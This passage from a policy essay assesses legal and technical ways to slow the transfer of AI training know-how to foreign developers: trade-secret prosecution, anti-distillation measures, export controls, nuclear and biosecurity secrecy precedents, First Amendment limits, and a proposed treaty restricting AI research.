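Copying a company's files is a more familiar crime. In January 2026 a court in California convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and former Google engineer, of stealing Google's secrets. He had copied large volumes of confidential material in 2022 and 2023, and the authorities arrested him in 2024. Toner told senators that Ding was the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act.

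The case shows how long a prosecution can take. If a secret loses half its value every six months, as in the earlier examples, material from early 2023 had lost about 98% of its value by the time of the verdict. A conviction punishes the thief and may deter others, but it can't take the information back. Much of what Ding took was about Google's AI chips, so the case is weaker evidence about the theft of training methods.

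Training methods are easier to steal without leaving evidence because, as Toner notes, an algorithmic secret may be only a few sentences long. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company develops its technology. Better security inside the companies, such as dividing secrets into compartments, would do more to prevent this kind of theft than the threat of a trial several years later.

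It is less clear whether distillation is a crime. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google treat it as a breach of contract. Toner thinks a court might consider distillation improper acquisition of trade secrets if it let a competitor recreate the companies' training data. American AI companies would also be awkward plaintiffs, since authors and publishers are suing several of them for training on other people's work.

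### How much delay could this buy?

A delay at Z.ai is the first reported sign that the companies' defences are slowing a follower. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but missed that date, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One person familiar with the matter said better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same person said new American limits on renting chips abroad could push the release into early 2027 or later.

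This suggests that the safeguards delayed the model by a month or two at most. The evidence is weak because it depends on one unnamed person. GLM-5.5's size might have delayed it anyway, since it has about 3 trillion weights, four times as many as the model Z.ai released in the meantime. Moonshot's problem is mainly compute. A person familiar with the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas chips.

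We can make a separate estimate from the compute that distillation saves. Suppose it makes a follower's training four times as efficient, and defences reduce that to a factor of r. If the follower's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the delay in months is:

delay = 12 × log(4/r) / log(g)

Under the earlier assumptions, g is about 12 if the follower's chips and methods both keep improving. If the follower can't get any more chips, only its methods improve and g is about 3.

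| Saving that remains (r) | Delay if compute keeps growing | Delay if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.4 months | 3.1 months |
| 2x | 3.3 months | 7.6 months |
| None | 6.7 months | 15.1 months |

The 6.7 months is close to the Institute for Progress's estimate that distillation shortens the American lead by 6.5 months, though I picked the fourfold saving and both numbers are rough. Nobody can expect to stop distillation completely while American companies sell their best models to millions of people. A reasonable guess is that account checks, hidden reasoning and shared information could together preserve one to three months of the lead. They could preserve more if the new chip rules work, because a follower that can't buy more compute needs longer to make up for losing access to the model it was distilling.

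## Can governments restrict the publication and transfer of know-how?

AI companies can guard their own methods, but they can't stop a university or a competitor from discovering the same methods and publishing them. Governments have more power. They can require a licence to send technical information abroad, classify information as secret, ask scientists not to publish, or ban a line of research. They have tried most of these measures with cryptography, nuclear weapons or dangerous viruses, so we have some evidence of how well the measures work.

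### Export controls and the exception for publication

American export law covers information as well as goods. Sending know-how abroad may require a licence if it is for making a product on the control list. Sharing such know-how with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, known as a "deemed export". A company that needs a licence to send a chip design to Beijing therefore also needs one to show it to a Chinese engineer in California, unless she is a permanent resident.

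The main export regulations don't cover anything already published, or fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The policy on fundamental research goes back to National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in 1985 after a long argument about Soviet access to American universities. The directive kept fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and required any exceptions to be restricted through classification.

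Export controls can stop a private transfer of know-how but not its publication. A company's secret training recipe isn't fundamental research, so the government could require a licence before the company emailed it to a developer in China. The company would need no licence to post the recipe on its website.

Some private transfers already need a licence. Z.ai is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so an American engineer who sent it an unpublished method without a licence would probably break the law. She could still publish the method in a paper that Z.ai could read. In 2019 the engineering association IEEE barred Huawei's staff from reviewing papers after Huawei was added to the list, but lifted the ban within days, once the department clarified the rules.

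### The 2025 rule on model weights

The United States has come closest to controlling frontier AI itself with a rule of January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) introduced controls on advanced chips and on the weights of certain closed models. The weights rule required a licence to export models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP to almost every country, with exceptions for some allies. It didn't cover the methods used to train those models.

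Open-weight models were exempt, and they also affected the limit for closed ones. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that a closed model was exempt if it had been trained with less compute than the most advanced open-weight model. If somebody had released the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, every closed model trained with less compute than that would have been exempt too. In principle, a Chinese developer could have loosened an American export control by publishing a large enough model.

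A government can introduce an export control very quickly, and its successor can abandon it just as fast. The bureau's AI rule took effect on the day of its release, and the public had until 15 May to comment, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it.

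### What happened with cryptography

In the early 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon for export purposes. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. Officials told him he needed a licence to publish them, so he sued. A district court ruled in 1996 that his source code was speech, and an appeals court panel sided with him in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case. Before the rehearing, the government loosened its rules, and since January 2000 people have been able to post encryption source code online after notifying officials. Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal obstacles to restricting AI, that the Bernstein ruling doesn't bind later courts.

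By then the controls had become slightly absurd, because the government restricted encryption code on a disk but not the same code in a book. In 1997 supporters of PGP, a popular encryption program, shipped thousands of printed pages of its source code to Europe, where volunteers scanned them and rebuilt the program.

The controls did have some effect on large companies. For several years American firms sold foreigners web browsers with deliberately weak encryption, because they couldn't risk breaking the law. That suggests export controls could stop OpenAI or Google from selling a training recipe to a foreign developer. But these companies don't want to sell their recipes, and the people most likely to publish one are academics and foreign developers, whom the controls wouldn't stop.

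### China's controls

China's government also keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In August 2020 it added algorithms for personalised recommendations, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok's American business. In January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with export rules. Manus makes AI agents and had moved from China to Singapore before the sale.

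China restricts people's movements more directly than the United States does. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. The Information reported around then that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports.

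These restrictions probably keep some tacit knowledge in China, but researchers who can't travel also miss conferences and conversations where they might have learned from American colleagues. Meanwhile, Chinese companies have kept publishing model weights and technical reports. China's government could stop this quickly, since it has a lot of power over its companies and faces no equivalent of the First Amendment. If it did, American developers would lose access to ideas from companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, and so would Chinese developers that learn from each other's papers.

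### Information that is secret from birth

Classification restricts publication as well as transfer, but the American government can ordinarily classify only information that it owns, controls or pays for, which normally excludes a company's training recipe.

Nuclear weapons are the exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about designing or making them is "born secret", meaning it is "restricted data" from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person works for a university or a private company. Mark and Scher consider the law a reasonable precedent for classifying AI research, but think Congress would have to pass a new law to do it.

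The Supreme Court has never ruled on born secrecy, and only one court has directly considered whether the government can enforce it against a publisher. In 1979 a magazine called *The Progressive* planned to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The author had no security clearance and had worked out the design from public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication, reasoning that a nuclear war could end every right, including free speech. About six months later, a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published its article.

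### What nuclear secrecy delayed

Eighty years after the first bomb, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group is known to have one. Secrecy may explain only part of this, because bombs also need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are extremely hard to make.

A government experiment in the 1960s helps to separate the two obstacles. The Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb using only public information. After about three years they had a credible design, though they didn't have to build it. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) and concluded that designers depend heavily on judgment acquired through practice. They argued that this knowledge could be lost if a generation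 of designers retired without training successors.

The early atomic bomb programmes show that documents alone were not enough to build a bomb. The Manhattan Project took about three years. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American design from its spies but still needed four years after the war. Britain took more than five, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Both countries also had to build reactors and factories, so we can't attribute the whole delay to missing skill.

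Secrecy about the hydrogen bomb gave the United States a lead of about three years over the Soviet Union and five over Britain, and both countries worked out a two-stage design largely on their own. By comparison, DeepSeek released a reasoning model a little over four months after OpenAI announced that one was possible.

AI know-how would be harder to classify than nuclear know-how. The government ran the Manhattan Project, so it knew what the secrets were and who held them. Private companies hold the best AI training methods, and officials would have to learn those methods before they could decide which to classify. The companies also employ many foreign researchers and sell millions of people products based on those methods.

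Chips are the nearest equivalent to enriched uranium. They are expensive, few companies can make them, and they can't be sent electronically. But they have many legitimate uses, millions are already in circulation, and better methods keep reducing the number needed for a given capability. If the nuclear case is any guide, a government that wants a long delay should focus mainly on restricting chips, and use secrecy about methods to gain a few more months.

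### When scientists agree to keep quiet

Before nuclear secrecy laws existed, physicists tried to restrict publication themselves. Leo Szilard started asking colleagues to withhold results on uranium fission in early 1939. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published evidence that a chain reaction might be possible. The effort went better in 1940, when American physicists set up a committee to review sensitive papers and journals agreed to hold them back. The withheld results included Fermi's measurement of graphite, which might have changed Germany's choice of reactor had it been published.

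The halt in publication also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that papers on fission had disappeared from American and British journals. He guessed that the scientists who had been publishing them were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a programme. A sudden halt in publication on some branch of AI research could similarly show competitors where to look.

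A more recent attempt concerned H5N1 bird flu, which often kills the people it infects but rarely passes between them. In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, made versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. That December an American advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the papers without the details needed to repeat the work. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in such experiments, which lasted about a year.

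The plan to withhold the details failed because nobody found a workable way to share them only with the scientists and health officials who needed them. In March the board reviewed revised versions of both papers and approved them, one by 12 votes to 6. Meanwhile, the Dutch government insisted that Fouchier get an export licence before sending his revised paper to *Science*. He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April. The papers appeared in full in May and June.

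Publication was delayed by about six months. For a dangerous virus, that may be too short to matter much, because the recipe is still dangerous years later. Six months could be more useful for a training method if the period in which secrecy matters is about to end.

AI researchers would be harder to persuade, though. Physicists in 1940 were afraid of Hitler, and were few enough that Szilard could write to many of them personally. The flu researchers depended on public grants and on two journals. An AI researcher can post a paper online without asking an editor, and may work for a company whose business depends on attracting attention. American frontier companies already keep their best methods secret, so a voluntary pact would need to include university researchers and Chinese developers to make much difference. Two of those developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, have so far gained from being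 open.

### Could the United States ban publication of AI research?

A law against publishing certain training methods would immediately raise First Amendment problems. American courts call an order not to publish a "prior restraint" and presume that it is unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Lawyers read the case as allowing such an order only if publication is sure to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

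Few training methods would meet that test. If a paper explains how to train a model with 30% less compute, any harm depends on somebody using the method months later, and then on what they or others do with the model. A short recipe for making an open-weight model good at designing pathogens would come much closer to meeting the test.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not model weights. People write algorithms, read them and argue about them, whereas model weights are a list of a trillion numbers that instruct a machine. A government would therefore find it easier to restrict a finished model than the know-how behind it. Courts might protect company research less than university research, but if a ban covered only companies, universities could still publish such know-how.

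Narrower restrictions are easier to defend in court. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to teach peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist groups, even without proof that the groups were about to attack anyone. Mark and Scher cite the case in support of limits on releasing dangerous models. I think it might also help defend a ban on privately coaching named foreign developers, although a court could easily distinguish an AI company from a terrorist group.

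Secrecy that people agree to in advance is legally safer still. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review before publication. If the government paid a company to develop training methods under a classified contract, it could require the same promise from the staff involved.

### Who would write the rules?

Even a constitutional restriction needs an agency with the power to enforce it. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that agencies need clear authority from Congress to decide questions of great economic or political importance, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency could classify AI research or control AI models in general. They doubt that the president could rely on the Defense Production Act, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for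 national defence, not to restrict access to information.

If Congress did create the power, ordinary procedure would be slow. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a significant draft rule. The public then usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second White House review can take another 90. Together these steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the time the agency needs to write the rule and answer the comments. A standard form for collecting information from companies needs its own approval, which by Mark and Scher's figures takes 208 days plus a final review of up to 60 more.

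Congress can waive most of these steps, and agencies can skip public comment in an emergency or for rules on military or foreign affairs. But a rushed rule would be easier to challenge if the agency couldn't explain why it restricted some training methods and not others. These methods also change so quickly that the agency would have to keep revising which ones the rule covers.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025), proposes avoiding some of this by applying rules to companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research or compute, rather than to models above a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten such companies in the United States. They argue that thresholds based on models go out of date. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini was better at coding than many larger models but almost certainly fell below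 the usual threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

Ball and Ramakrishnan mention that such a law could cover the handling of new algorithmic secrets, though they don't endorse particular requirements. It could, for instance, require large developers to meet RAND's security level 2 or 3. It would have to leave researchers free to speak about safety problems, but would raise fewer constitutional difficulties than a publication ban because the companies already want to keep these secrets. It would do nothing about methods that other people discover.

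### A treaty against the research itself

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. It comes from staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. The paper's draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Groups of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, would have to be in monitored data centres.

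The treaty restricts research because better methods would gradually defeat the limits on compute. If methods become 3x more efficient each year, after t years a developer needs only this much compute to match what 10²⁴ FLOP can do today:

compute needed = 10²⁴ / 3^t

After a little over four years, that falls to 10²² FLOP, which would need no approval. By MIRI's figures, 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations and about a week to perform 10²². A hobbyist with half a million dollars could then do in a week what the treaty was meant to prohibit. This could take longer, because gains found on large computers may not all carry over to small ones, or a single breakthrough could make it happen sooner. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

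The restricted research would include better ways to train general-purpose models, training methods designed to avoid monitoring, and more efficient AI chips. An international body would classify each topic as "controlled" or "banned" and monitor the controlled research. Governments would have to stop people in their countries from funding, teaching or publishing anything banned. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

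### How would anyone check?

MIRI's draft relies on monitoring the people who might have ideas, because inspectors can't detect ideas the way they can count chips or measure a data centre's electricity use. It estimates that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked, place auditors in high-risk organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. A version of the same article on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (*Article IX*) would also monitor researchers' whereabouts.

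Inspectors would have a second chance to catch violations when somebody tried to use a new method. Training runs between the two thresholds could use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of illegal research. This is probably the best part of the plan, because it would let inspectors detect hidden research through chips they can already monitor. A developer could still save its discoveries until it left the treaty.

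Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice large secret projects, but admit that a small project might involve only a few researchers and ordinary computers. A ban on publication would be easier to check than a ban on research, since anyone can read a journal, but checking it wouldn't reveal whether the same work was continuing in private.

AI models that do research create a bigger problem, which has grown since MIRI wrote the draft treaty. In August 2025, it wasn't obvious that existing models could contribute much to creating superintelligence, so the treaty would let companies keep running them. A year later, Anthropic reported that Claude led about a quarter of its AI research. Interviewing 5,000 people won't reveal what thousands of copies of a model are working on, so inspectors would need to monitor how companies use their existing models. MIRI acknowledges that this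 is much harder than detecting a new training run.

The proposal also gives governments a worrying amount of power over scientists. MIRI replies that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence, a much greater concentration of power. That reply will persuade only people who think that superintelligence is likely soon and that the treaty would prevent it. A permanent register of AI researchers is hard to justify to anyone who doubts either claim.

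Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist, and suggest building up to it in stages. A partial version wouldn't last long. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that someone else would catch up in a couple of years if both countries stopped.

### Which measures could take effect within a year or two?

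The table gives my rough estimates of how long each measure would take from late 2026.

| Measure | New law needed? | Time to take effect | What it would reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary delay of papers | No | 1–3 months | Only those who agree |
| Export rule for unpublished methods | Probably not | 3–6 months | Private transfers to foreign companies and some foreign staff |
| Secrecy terms in government contracts | No | 6–12 months | Work the government pays for |
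| Security duties for large developers | Yes | 1–2 years | Secrets those companies hold |
| Classification of private AI research | Yes | 2 years or more, plus lawsuits | Companies and universities in one country |
| Treaty restricting research | Yes, in many countries | Several years | Most researchers, if governments can verify it |

If the window closes between January and September 2027, only the first three measures could make much difference before then, and none of them would stop a determined academic from publishing.

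*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) at the Institute for Progress, lists 23 near-term measures. They want to extend the American lead and recommend tighter chip controls, action against distillation and better security for model weights. None of the measures would restrict the publication of training methods. They may have left this out because they were looking for measures with few drawbacks, but the omission still suggests that such a restriction isn't an obvious first step, even for people who worry about the same problem.

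An export rule is the most practical of the government measures, but it would be awkward to write because a public list of controlled methods would reveal to competitors which ideas work. The government could avoid this by covering any unpublished method that makes frontier training substantially more efficient, and applying the rule only to companies above a certain size. It would then need to keep what those companies disclose about their methods confidential.

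The rule for foreign staff would need even more care, because if every Chinese researcher at a frontier company suddenly needed a licence to do her job, some would leave and take what they knew with them. Exempting current employees who already meet the company's security rules would avoid most of that damage. With that exemption, the rule would mainly deter private deals and consulting for foreign developers. Companies already forbid most of this, so I expect the rule would add weeks to a follower's lag, probably not months.
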